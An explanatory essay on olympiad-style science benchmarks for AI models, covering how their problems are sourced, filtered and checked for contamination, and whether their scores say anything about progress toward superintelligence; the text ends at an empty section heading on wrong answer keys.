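# Olympiad-style science benchmarks for AI models and the claim that they measure progress toward superintelligence

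## Science olympiads, AI benchmarks and the claim about superintelligence

A science olympiad is a yearly competition in which secondary-school students from many countries solve hard problems in one subject under exam conditions. Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, astronomy, geography and computing all have such contests. AI researchers have used olympiad problems, or written new ones at the same level, to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. In June 2024 a group centred on Shanghai Jiao Tong University released OlympicArena, a benchmark with the words "for Superintelligent AI" in its title. Superintelligence means, roughly, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. It is hard to judge how much researchers can learn about such an AI from scores on problems for gifted teenagers, partly because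 the claim that these scores measure progress toward superintelligence can mean several different things.

### What the olympiads ask of people

According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, the contest first took place in Romania in 1959, and over 100 countries now send teams. Each country may enter up to six students, who must be about twenty or younger and not yet at university. Under the contest's *Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no calculators, books or tables. The problems cover pre-university mathematics and should be new, so that no contestant has met them in another competition. Contestants write out their solutions, and markers give each one a whole number of points from 0 to 7 under an agreed scheme, for a maximum total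 of 42.

The International Physics Olympiad also tests practical work. Under its statutes, teams of up to five students sit a five-hour theory exam with three problems, worth 30 marks, and, after at least a day's rest, a five-hour experimental exam worth 20. Standard school mathematics should be enough to solve every problem, and the organisers must explain any fact a problem needs from outside the syllabus. They also aim for about half the contestants to earn more than half the marks. The exams are hard because of what students must do with school-level knowledge.

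Olympiads award medals to fixed shares of contestants. In physics, the organisers set the cutoffs after a first round of marking so that 8% of contestants win gold, 25% win gold or silver, and 50% win a medal. Honourable mentions take the total to 67%. The mathematics rules normally cap medals at half the contestants, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Contestants without a medal get an honourable mention if they solve one problem completely. A gold medal therefore means that a student finished near the top of a group already selected nationally, and the score needed for it can change from year to year. The mathematics olympiad's stated aims are to find and encourage gifted young people, build friendships among mathematicians, share school practice and promote the subject. They do not include measuring human or machine intelligence.

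### From knowledge tests to olympiad problems

AI researchers turned to these contests because models kept getting close to full marks on easier tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used of the earlier benchmarks. It has 57 multiple-choice tasks, ranging from elementary to professional level, in subjects as different as psychology and physics. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for a professional psychology exam. The test measures how well models can recall useful knowledge from the huge amounts of internet text they learn from.

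A few years later, Rein and colleagues released GPQA, whose questions were meant to be impossible to answer by looking things up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives the main figures. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 four-option questions. Other people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they spent over half an hour on average with full web access. Guessing would have earned them 25%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

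He, Luo and colleagues (2024) noted in *OlympiadBench* that GPT-4, with careful prompting, had scored 97.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 84.3% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Yet they judged that no language model could reason like an expert mathematician on its own or fully assist mathematicians with complex problems, so they built a harder test. The same gap suggests, though they don't discuss it, that a high score on the harder test might not show those abilities either.

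Their successor, OlympiadBench, appeared in February 2024 with "promoting AGI" in its title. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. The benchmark has 8,476 problems, 6,142 in mathematics and 2,334 in physics, and more than half include images. Chaoqun He and colleagues wanted open-ended questions instead of multiple choice, and contest archives offered these along with expert solutions. They also wanted a benchmark to represent "the pinnacle of human intellectual achievement". That phrase overstates the level of school competitions, and it overstates the level of this collection even more, since 66% of its problems are at the level of the Chinese college entrance exam. Even so, the best model tested at the time, GPT-4V, scored 17.97% overall and only 10.74% in physics.

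Four months later, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OlympicArena*, widened the idea to seven subjects, with 11,163 problems in English and Chinese from 62 competitions, many of them national or university contests. They objected that most questions in the earlier multi-subject exams tested knowledge, which language models already had in quantity. They wanted to test what they call cognitive reasoning, the ability to draw meaningful conclusions from incomplete and inconsistent knowledge in complex situations. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 39.97%. It got 56.23% of the geography questions and 28.67% of the mathematics questions right, and a single attempt at a programming problem succeeded about 9% of the time.

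The *OlympicArena* team's slides for the NeurIPS 2024 conference divide this history into three stages. The first consists of benchmarks for special tasks, such as recognising images, and the second of broad knowledge tests, such as MMLU. The third is a question mark next to the words "AGI" and "Superintelligence", and the team proposes olympiad problems as suitable material for it. The team also notes that OpenAI's o1 had by then reached 94.8% on MATH, which strengthened the case for a harder test. But a harder test is not necessarily a test for superintelligence, and whether it is one depends on what superintelligence is.

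### What AGI and superintelligence mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and influential definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Beating the best people in one field is not enough. Bostrom's definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he does not count them as intellects, and they do many things worse than one person. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

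Later writers set both lower and higher standards. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, distinguishes a "weakly superhuman" machine, which beats all humans most of the time, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which beats them all by a significant margin. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, except where perfect play is possible, as in noughts and crosses, where a careful child can force a draw. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is stricter still and requires a superintelligence to outperform human experts collectively. On that definition, an AI could be a better physicist than any living physicist and still not qualify, because physicists work together and build on each other's results.

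AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and people disagree even more about what it means. OpenAI's charter ties it to economically valuable work, while others tie it to the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine such definitions and concluded that they involved two separate quantities. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Combining the two gives a grid, shown here with some of the paper's examples from 2023 and without its top row, level 0, which is for systems that involve no AI.

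| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
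| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet; this cell is superintelligence |

A general system's level depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put chatbots at level 1 even though they already rated them "Competent" at short essays and simple coding. The clearest contrast is AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. They judge that it outperforms the world's top scientists at this task, and since it does nothing else, they place it at the highest level for narrow systems.

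A high olympiad score moves a system down the rows of this grid for a certain group of tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about which column the system belongs in. Seven sciences are a broader range than protein folding, but they are a small part of what Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to cover, which includes social intelligence, creativity, learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The grid has no cell for a system that is somewhat general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this objection in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality in place of the two columns. Their version suits olympiad results better, because a model that can do seven school sciences is more general than a protein-folding system but not fully general.

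Other work suggests that a capable model's abilities can be uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures models against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using ten broad domains from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Models did well in domains that rely on knowledge but badly at storing long-term memories, which an exam of a few hours barely tests. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, existing tests as a group still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

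### The claim in its authors' words

The central statement is in the abstract of the OlympicArena paper, where Huang and colleagues write that through the benchmark "we aim to advance AI towards superintelligence", and so equip it for harder problems in science and beyond. The introduction gives a loose reason, that cognitive reasoning is "a crucial element in the pursuit of AGI and, potentially, superintelligence". It does not define superintelligence and only cites a 2023 OpenAI blog post about the company's research on controlling superintelligent AI.

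Huang and colleagues make a more modest claim in their closing pages. They call the benchmark a stepping stone for AI in science and engineering, concede that it tests only the ability to solve complex problems, and hope that later versions will measure how well AI helps with real scientific work. The conference slides end with a question to the audience about whether olympiads are sufficient to benchmark AI at all.

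*OlympicArena Medal Ranks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up report released within weeks, used a medal table to rank which AI was the most intelligent so far. GPT-4o finished just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with overall scores of 40.47% and 39.24%. From results of this size, the report concludes that "we still have a long way to go before achieving superintelligence". The original paper's abstract expresses a hope about what the benchmark will do for AI, whereas the report uses scores to measure how far AI has come. Those scores are also old, and the leaderboard on the *OlympicArena* project page stops in August 2024.

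### Four readings

The claim that an olympiad-style benchmark is related to superintelligence can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

It may mean that the benchmark is a useful *target*, because a hard, broad test with checkable answers may push developers towards better models. This is the most literal reading of "we aim to advance AI", and also of "promoting AGI" in the title of OlympiadBench. This claim is about the benchmark's effect on developers, so it could be true even if the test measured little, provided that the work of raising the score produced methods useful elsewhere.

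It may mean that a rising score is a *signal* of progress. For this to hold, the rise has to be more likely if AI is approaching superintelligence than if it is not:

$$P(\text{score rises} \mid \text{approaching}) > P(\text{score rises} \mid \text{not approaching})$$

The ratio of the two probabilities determines how much anyone should learn from the rise in scores. If the ratio is close to 1, the rise is only weak evidence. Treating the benchmarks as targets can lower the ratio, because scores will tend to go up in both cases once developers train specifically for contest problems.

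A high score may be a *requirement* for superintelligence. This nearly follows from Bostrom's definition, because an intellect much smarter than the best humans in practically every field should be able to do school physics. "Practically" allows a few exceptions, and a system could also fail by accident, for example because of a misprinted diagram. On the grid of Morris and colleagues, a system falls short of AGI at a given level if there are "tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform". Most people, including most skilled adults, cannot typically solve olympiad problems, so failing at them does not show that a system is not AGI, but it does count against superintelligence, which has to outperform everyone, including medallists.

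The most ambitious reading is that a high score proves superintelligence. This is the converse of the claim that superintelligence requires a high score, and neither claim implies the other. AlphaFold achieves superhuman results without having general superhuman ability. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed as a test of AGI, among them understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Failing some of the tasks may rule a system out, but passing them all may not be enough. They would accept passing most of a benchmark as good evidence of generality for practical purposes if the benchmark were broad enough and testers kept adding new tasks. A fixed set of contest problems is far from meeting those conditions. Huang and colleagues do not claim that a high score proves superintelligence, but they invite that reading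 by looking for the "most intelligent" AI in a table of exam results.

Their remark about the "long way to go" combines two of the readings. Low scores show that superintelligence has not arrived only if it requires a high score, and they show that it is a *long way* off only if scores also track the distance to it fairly steadily. The first conclusion is much safer than the second, since a model at 40% could be many years from superintelligence, or it could reach 90% on the same test a year later and the remaining distance would still be unknown.

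### From a marked answer to a statement about superintelligence

A benchmark result starts as a large number of small facts, each of the form "the model gave this answer to this problem". To get from there to a sentence about superintelligence, a reader has to accept a series of inferences:

1. The problems are a fair sample of olympiad-level work in their subjects.
2. The model worked the answers out, without having met the problems or their solutions in its training data, and the official answers are correct.
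3. The grader gave marks where the model deserved them, for sound reasoning as well as for a matching final answer.
4. The averages and rankings across problems and subjects reflect real differences between models.
5. A score that would have earned a student a medal means something similar when a model gets it.
6. A change in scores over time tracks a change in the models, even when the best of them are near the top of the scale.
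7. The scores measure a general ability, such as scientific reasoning, and not just a knack for contest problems.
8. That ability carries over to research and paid work, where nobody has prepared the question.
9. Success on problems that people have already solved says something about performance beyond the best people.

The four readings depend on different parts of this list. Someone who uses a low score to argue that superintelligence has not arrived needs correct official answers and fair marking, but can ignore leaked problems, which would only have raised the score, and the question of whether contest skill carries over to research. The proof reading depends on nearly the whole list, and most of all on the ninth inference. The signal reading depends heavily on the sixth and seventh, because a score that has stopped moving or that measures only exam technique cannot track much else.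 The target reading depends on little of the list. Evidence for it would have to come from the history of the models, and from whether developers who worked on olympiad problems ended up with systems that were better at anything else.

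## How the problems are chosen and prepared

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on where the problems come from. Researchers mainly collect old exam papers, convert each year's new exams soon after the contest, or have experts write unpublished problems. Old papers are cheap and plentiful, but they may be in the models' training data. New exams and unpublished problems lower that risk but give a much smaller test. Difficulty also depends on the source. Olympiad organisers set it for teenagers, whereas people who write new questions for AI often adjust them until current models fail, which changes the scores in ways that are easy to misread.

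### Collecting past papers

Huang and colleagues built OlympicArena from papers that competitions offer online as PDF files. They ran the files through Mathpix, which turns pages with formulas into text that a language model can read. For programming contests, they also collected test cases, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. About 30 university students with a background in science or engineering then split the papers into single problems and recorded the question, images, answer, unit, subject and language for each. They also added worked solutions for the 7,904 of 11,163 problems whose sources provided them.

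The form automatically flagged some mistakes, such as a "numerical" answer that contained a variable or an "expression" with an equals sign. Other annotators then reviewed the entries. Rules like these are good at finding answers in the wrong format, but they miss a wrong number in the right format. The second annotator would notice that error only by going back to the paper or solving the problem.

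Huang and colleagues then removed duplicates, since organisers sometimes use a problem in several exam papers in the same year. They compared problems by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They did this only within each competition, so a problem that two contests share could still be in the benchmark twice. Finally, they set aside 638 problems with step-by-step solutions for trial runs, and 548 whose answers, such as chemical equations or explanations, are too varied to check with simple matching rules. The remaining 9,977 form the official test, and the team keeps their answers private. This protects the test less than it would if the questions were new, because many organisers have already published their own answers.

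Huang and colleagues wanted to show that their problems need more than memory, so they used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, to sort problems into three difficulty levels: recalling knowledge, applying a simple concept, and "cognitive reasoning". To save money, they labelled only the validation set, and people checked the labels. But the levels describe the kind of thinking a problem needs much better than they describe how hard it is. The top level covers any problem that takes clear thinking and problem-solving techniques, so it could include both an easy puzzle and the last problem of an international final. Records of how many students solved each problem would have been a better measure of difficulty.

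The abstract's phrase "62 international Olympic competitions" makes the collection sound more elite than it is. Of the 3,233 mathematics problems, 79 come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while 825 come from rounds of a Chinese high-school league and 473 from a tournament at Stanford. (The list also includes Canada's Euclid contest twice, so there seem to be 61 competitions.) Physics and biology have more problems from their international olympiads, about 300 each. In biology, chemistry, geography and astronomy, the only Chinese source on the list has a code that starts with GAOKAO, the name of China's college entrance exam. If all the Chinese problems in those subjects come from that source, as the totals suggest, it supplies 2,822 problems, or a quarter of the benchmark. Each problem is in English or Chinese, not both, so a gap between a model's English and Chinese scores may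 only reflect different problems.

About 44% of the problems include images, which some of the models could not read, so in one experiment another AI model wrote captions to replace them. In a sample entry printed in the paper, the solver must fill in a diagram of nine squares, two of which already contain the numbers 7 and 9. The caption describes a bar graph with two sections, labelled 7 and 9. A model that had only this caption could not know which squares the numbers were in, so its failure would be no evidence about its mathematical ability.

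Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a different source for *PhysElite* because they worried that models had trained on the public archives. They gathered about 15,000 physics problems from the study materials of 15 prize-winning secondary-school students, scanned them, had physicists correct the text by hand, and removed near-duplicates. That left 11,586 problems in physics alone, more than OlympicArena has in seven subjects. Human experts assigned most of the difficulty ratings, from 1 to 7, where the problem setters had not. Although the students' folders were private, they included textbooks and past competition papers, so many of the problems may already have been public.

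### Converting each year's new exams

The second method uses exams that are only weeks or months old. For *ScienceArena*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prepared thirteen exams, mostly from 2025 and 2026: seven in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology. The biology exam is an exception because it comes from the 2023 olympiad, although the team gives August 2025 as its release date.

The conversion has five stages. A curator collects the official problems, figures, answers, solutions and marking schemes. Software then reads the pages using text recognition and AI models that can interpret images. Next, the team sorts the content into fixed fields, such as the question, the official solution, the maximum mark and the release date. Olympiad medallists check that nothing is missing, figures belong to the right questions, answers match the originals and the marks add up. Finally, the team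 exports the exam with one entry for each part of a question, in the original order.

Keeping the parts of an olympiad problem in order matters because later parts often use earlier results. Collections that split exams into separate items can lose this order. Marking schemes also matter because they let graders give points for a correct step in a failed solution, as human markers do.

Zhao and colleagues took more care with figures. For models that could not read images, they replaced the figures in the four 2026 exams with AI-written descriptions, which people reviewed one by one and corrected where necessary. To test how this affects scores, they gave 12 image-reading models 12 sub-questions that depend on an image, four from each science. The models earned 72.75% of the marks with the original image, 71.73% with a careful description, and 49.85% with no visual information. The difference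 of about one point between image and description could easily be chance. In chemistry, however, where the exact shape of a molecule matters, models scored about five points higher with the image than with the description. Twelve questions are a small sample, but the result suggests that replacing figures with good descriptions lowers scores little outside chemistry, while leaving figures out lowers them a lot.

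Any model trained after a contest may have had the exam in its training data, so researchers who rely on new exams have to repeat the work every year. They are also limited to the problems the organisers set, and an international physics theory exam has only three.

### Writing new problems

Researchers can get more unseen problems by having experts write them. For *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI had 42 former olympiad medallists and national team coaches, who had won 108 medals between them, write over 500 olympiad-style questions. The benchmark also has a set of research tasks written by other scientists. Each olympiad question had to be at least as hard as those at an international final, include all the information needed to solve it, and have a single number, formula or short phrase as its answer. At least one other expert reviewed each question, and if the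 writer and reviewer could not agree, they discarded it. After a final review, the team released 100 questions and held back the rest, partly to check later whether models had learned the public ones.

A problem could count as new even if its writer started from known ideas, as long as the writer changed or combined them in ways that were not obvious. One sample question asks for a point where a small object can stay at rest relative to two large masses that orbit each other. Astronomers call this point L3, and the answer is a standard approximation for its position. The wording may be new, but a model trained on some celestial mechanics can reproduce the result from memory. Some of the questions are in biology, but none of the five olympiads that Wang and colleagues list for the medallists is a biology olympiad, so coaches may have written those questions.

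Two broader benchmarks use the same method at a higher academic level. One, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contains 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics, and the rest range from chemistry to classics. Many need graduate training, but the organisers also welcomed questions that test highly specific knowledge, including trivia and local customs. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Failing to answer it is probably not a sign of poor reasoning in a person or a model.

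*ATLAS* (2025) describes a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that stays closer to the olympiad subjects. Its 798 questions, more than half of which have several parts, cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, computer science, earth science and materials science. Experts with at least doctoral-level training wrote them. Software compared each submission with web pages, academic papers and existing benchmarks, and an AI model scored its originality. Three anonymous reviewers from the same field then judged whether the question was correct, clear and hard enough, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

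Even this much review misses flaws. In a sample immunology question, the second part gives away the answer to the first. The first part is about which region of the protein MAVS binds RNA, and the second mentions that MAVS binds RNA "via its central disordered domain". After the human review, an AI agent also reformatted the reference answers and checked the science. In the team's own example, it replaced an expert's explanation of a chemical effect with a different one. The agent may well have been right, but then the reviewers had approved a wrong explanation, and a benchmark for AI came to depend partly on an AI's judgement of the right answer.

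### What adversarial filtering does to scores

All three expert-written benchmarks used adversarial filtering, in which the organisers dropped or rewrote candidate questions that current models answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam logged over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the roughly 13,000 that the models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers. Filtering makes a test harder, as intended, but it also has a side effect on the scores, which a small example shows.

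Suppose researchers have 1,000 questions and one model. The model never solves 600 of them and solves each of the other 400 half the time, because its answers vary by chance. Its average score is 20%. The researchers run it once and drop the roughly 200 questions it gets right. About 800 remain, including 200 that the model can sometimes solve but happened to miss. When they run the same model again, it solves about half of those 200. It therefore scores about 12.5% on a set of questions it had entirely missed the first time, although it is exactly as capable as before.

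The same calculation works for any mix of questions. If $p_i$ is the chance that the model solves question $i$ in one run, the question survives with probability $1-p_i$, and the expected score on a rerun is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average score before filtering and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the $p_i$, a measure of how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.06, so the score falls by 0.075. If the model had a 20% chance on every question, $\sigma^2$ would be zero and filtering would not lower its score at all.

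The exact rule matters as well. The *ATLAS* team ran models ten times and kept a question if they solved it in at most 40% of the attempts. Here is what different rules would do to the 1,000 questions in the example:

| Rule | Questions left | Score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| no filtering | 1,000 | 20% |
| drop if solved in a single run | about 800 | 12.5% |
| drop if solved in more than four of ten runs | about 750 | 10% |
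| drop if solved in any of ten runs | about 600 | almost 0% |

The ten-run rule removes easy questions more reliably. A question that a model solves 90% of the time has a one-in-ten chance of being kept after a single run, but almost no chance after ten runs under the 40% rule.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a rival model also averages 20%, but the questions it can solve are unrelated to those the first model can solve. The filter doesn't target the questions the rival can solve, so the rival still scores 20% on the remaining 800 and appears to be 7.5 points better. In practice, models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the gap smaller. But if the rival came out a year later, a reader might mistake the gap for a year of progress.

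Wang and colleagues tested draft questions on OpenAI's internal models, and they expect the benchmark to be biased against those models relative to others. GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad set with 77%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its lead might have been larger on unfiltered questions, depending on how similar it was to the internal models, which the researchers do not name.

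Phan and colleagues likewise describe the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam as "partially by design". GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. They attribute these nonzero scores to noise, as with the 200 lucky survivors in the example, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The final version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026), includes scores for models released after the benchmark. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, but Claude 4 Sonnet, another later model, scored only 7.8%. Models that weren't used to filter the questions therefore did not always score much higher, and most of GPT-5's gain is probably real.

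Filtering is also more likely to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had such an error and all of these passed the filter, they would have made up nearly 11% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers.

A low score on a newly filtered benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI is far from superintelligence, because the benchmark's makers selected questions that models tended to get wrong. OlympicArena's 40% score was more informative because Huang and colleagues kept problems whether or not models could solve them. It measured performance on exam papers that other people had written for another purpose.

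### What the methods leave out

None of these benchmarks includes laboratory work. Zhao and colleagues use only theory papers because experiments need equipment and supervision, so full marks on their version of the International Physics Olympiad equal only 30 of the 50 marks available to a student. FrontierScience is text-only and has no experiments either. Readers can easily forget this when a headline compares a model with a gold medallist.

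A less obvious omission is problems whose answers are hard to check. Many mathematics olympiad problems ask for a proof. OlympicArena sorts its answers into 13 types, such as numbers, intervals, equations and computer code, but has no type for proofs. Anything that does not fit goes under "others", which has 548 problems, less than 5% of the total. Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions. About 10% of the questions in ATLAS ask for an explanation or description, while over 70% are calculations and derivations.

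The need for short answers can change the balance between sciences. Wang and colleagues include fewer olympiad questions in biology than in physics or chemistry because biology questions that end in a number or a formula are harder to write. A model's overall score then depends more on the sciences that are easier to mark. ScienceArena avoids much of this problem by using official marking schemes, which cover long answers, but it can include only contests that publish the necessary material. It has no mathematics, astronomy or geography, and its single biology exam has a fixed answer key.

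People who write or collect problems do part of a scientist's job in advance by deciding what is worth asking and making sure the question has an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark gives little evidence of whether a model can propose new hypotheses or research directions, and this is at least as true of the other benchmarks.

### Many subjects, or problems that combine them

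"Multidisciplinary" can mean that a test has separate problems in several sciences, or that a single problem requires knowledge from more than one. The second is closer to what scientists need when, for instance, they use physics to work out how a protein folds. Huang and colleagues justify their choice of olympiad problems partly by their "interdisciplinary nature", yet they file each problem under one subject, and the seven subject totals add up to exactly 11,163. Some of the problems surely do combine fields, since astronomy papers are full of physics, but nobody can use the labels to find those problems or score them separately.

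*ATLAS* makes the stronger claim that its questions test whether models can integrate knowledge across scientific domains. But it also counts each question under one subject, and the question's three reviewers all come from that subject. The two sample questions, a counting problem in algebra and the immunology question, do not support the claim either. ScienceArena and FrontierScience also report results separately for physics, chemistry and biology.

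These benchmarks can show that one model handles several sciences, which is more than most people can do. But a model that did well in both physics and biology and failed when a problem needed both would still look very capable on all of them. To test whether a model can combine fields, researchers would need to mark the questions that draw on two fields and compare its results on those with its results on each field alone.

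## Leaked problems and wrong answer keys

A benchmark score reflects a model's ability only if the model worked out its answers and the official answers are correct. Contamination, meaning that test problems or their answers were in the model's training data, tends to raise scores. Wrong official answers lower scores, and the effect is largest for strong models.

### How contamination raises a score

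Suppose a model can solve 40% of a benchmark's problems by itself, and also remembers the answers to a random 20% of the problems from its training. It gets the 40% right, plus a fifth of the rest, and so it scores 52%. If $a$ is the share of problems it can solve and $c$ is the share it remembers, then

$$\text{score} = a + c(1-a)$$

The extra 12 points would disappear on a new set of equally hard problems. A model that could solve 80% of the problems would gain only 4 points from the same leak, so contamination also makes weak models look closer to strong ones.

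Past olympiad papers are especially exposed to leakage because organisers publish them with solutions, and teachers and students then copy, translate and discuss them online. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of web text and rarely disclose exactly what it contains. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as contamination when developers use a benchmark to tune a model or choose between versions of it. If a company tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on a 30-problem exam, part of the winning score is luck, even if none of the problems were in the training data.

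### OlympicArena's leak test

Huang and colleagues looked for leaks in OlympicArena with a method called n-gram prediction accuracy. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or word fragments. The method has three steps:

1. Pick several starting points in the text of a problem.
2. Give the model the text up to each starting point and ask it to predict the next n-gram.
3. Flag the problem if every prediction is right.

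A model that has never seen the problem may still guess one of the continuations, since exam questions use many stock phrases, but it is unlikely to guess them all. A flag is therefore fairly good evidence of a leak. The largest count that Huang and colleagues mention is 43 flagged problems, or 0.4% of the benchmark, for the base model behind Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B-Chat. (A base model is a language model before its developer trains it to act as a chatbot.) The chat models correctly answered only some of the flagged problems. Huang and colleagues conclude that leakage was minimal.

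The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model has partly memorised a problem and gets each continuation right 80% of the time. It would get the continuations from all five starting points right only 33% of the time, so the test would miss about two out of three such problems. The test is even less likely to catch a model that learned a problem from a paraphrase or a translation, because the model would know the content but not the exact words. OlympicArena has each problem in only one language, so a model could have studied the Chinese version of a physics problem and not be flagged on the English one. Training on a forum post that explains the solution without repeating the question would also be hard to detect.

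The test measures how well a model can recite a question, but a leak raises the model's benchmark score only if it remembers the answer or the method. The flagged problems that models failed to solve suggest that a model can know a question without knowing the answer, and it could just as well remember an answer without being able to recite the question. Huang and colleagues also ran the test only on the base and text-only chat models available to them. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, which had the highest score. The phrase "rigorously examined for data leakage" in the paper's abstract is too strong for this test.

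### Finding problems that models have not seen

Researchers can also use problems that are unlikely to be in models' training data. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) took the 200 problems of its OlymMATH benchmark from printed magazines, textbooks and competition materials rather than websites. This works only if nobody has posted the same problems online, which is hard to confirm.

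Sun and colleagues found that models generally did better on English translations of the problems than on the Chinese originals. This is slightly reassuring, because the opposite would be more likely if the models had memorised many of the originals. But the team suggests that models are better at English tasks because English dominates their training data. That advantage could hide some memorisation. The team has since put the problems online with 582,400 AI-written solutions, so later models may well have trained on them.

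New contests offer a test less affected by leaked problems. Balunovic and colleagues ran models on seven sets of competition problems from 2025, usually within hours or days of each contest. They then used the results to check an older exam, the 2024 AIME, for contamination. The AIME, a US contest that helps select students for the national olympiad, has 30 problems a year across two papers.

A model might do better on the 2024 exam because it was easier, so the team used students' results to adjust for difficulty. For example, if students at a given percentile scored 60% in 2025 and 65% in 2024, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 65% in 2024. Many models beat their expected 2024 scores, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. QwQ-Preview-32B, another Alibaba model, beat its expected score by about 40 points. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a student-run tournament at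 Harvard and MIT, perhaps because it is less well known and developers are less likely to include it in training data.

This is more convincing for some models than for others. With only 30 problems a year, scores are noisy, and some of the noise affects every model because they all face the same problems. If the 2025 exam happened to contain more problems that are hard for AI but not for students, many models would look contaminated when they weren't. That could explain some of the smaller gaps, but it is a poor explanation for one model's 40-point gap when others faced the same problems.

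Contamination doesn't explain most of the progress in mathematics. The same team found in February 2025 that reasoning models' performance on older contests carried over well to new ones.

Even a new exam may contain problems similar to old ones. The team searched the web with Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, over a quarter of the exam, and of one HMMT problem. These were mostly easier problems, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results. A company could also, in theory, update a closed model between the contest and the model's evaluation, although training normally takes much longer.

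### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 2025 olympiads

In the sciences, the best example of a test on unseen exams comes from ScienceArena. Zhao and colleagues compared the release dates of models and exams and found only one "narrow" case they would call a holdout, meaning a test on material released after the model. Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025. The theory exams of that year's international olympiads followed on 10 July in chemistry and 21 July in physics. Olympiad medallists marked the model's answers. It scored 36.71 out of 60 in chemistry, where the gold cutoff was 36.6, and 24.1 out of 30 in physics, where the cutoff was 23.4.

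Zhao and colleagues still do not call this proof that the model had no exposure to the problems. A company can change the system behind a model's name after the release date, and outsiders usually can't tell which version answered their questions or when its training data ended. The problems may also have resembled older ones, as some did in the AIME. In chemistry, the margin was about a tenth of a mark, so one familiar step could have made the difference between gold and silver.

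The same benchmark allows another rough check for memorisation, which Zhao and colleagues do not make. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 29.45 out of 30 on the 2025 physics exam, which had been public for months, and 29.75 on the July 2026 exam. In chemistry, its score rose from 48.95 to 54.18 out of 60. If memory of the 2025 papers had contributed much to the earlier scores, a drop would have been more likely. The 2026 exams may have been easier, and the model also received the original images and was graded under a different setup. Still, the results make memorisation a less plausible explanation for the high 2025 scores.

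### How wrong keys cap a score

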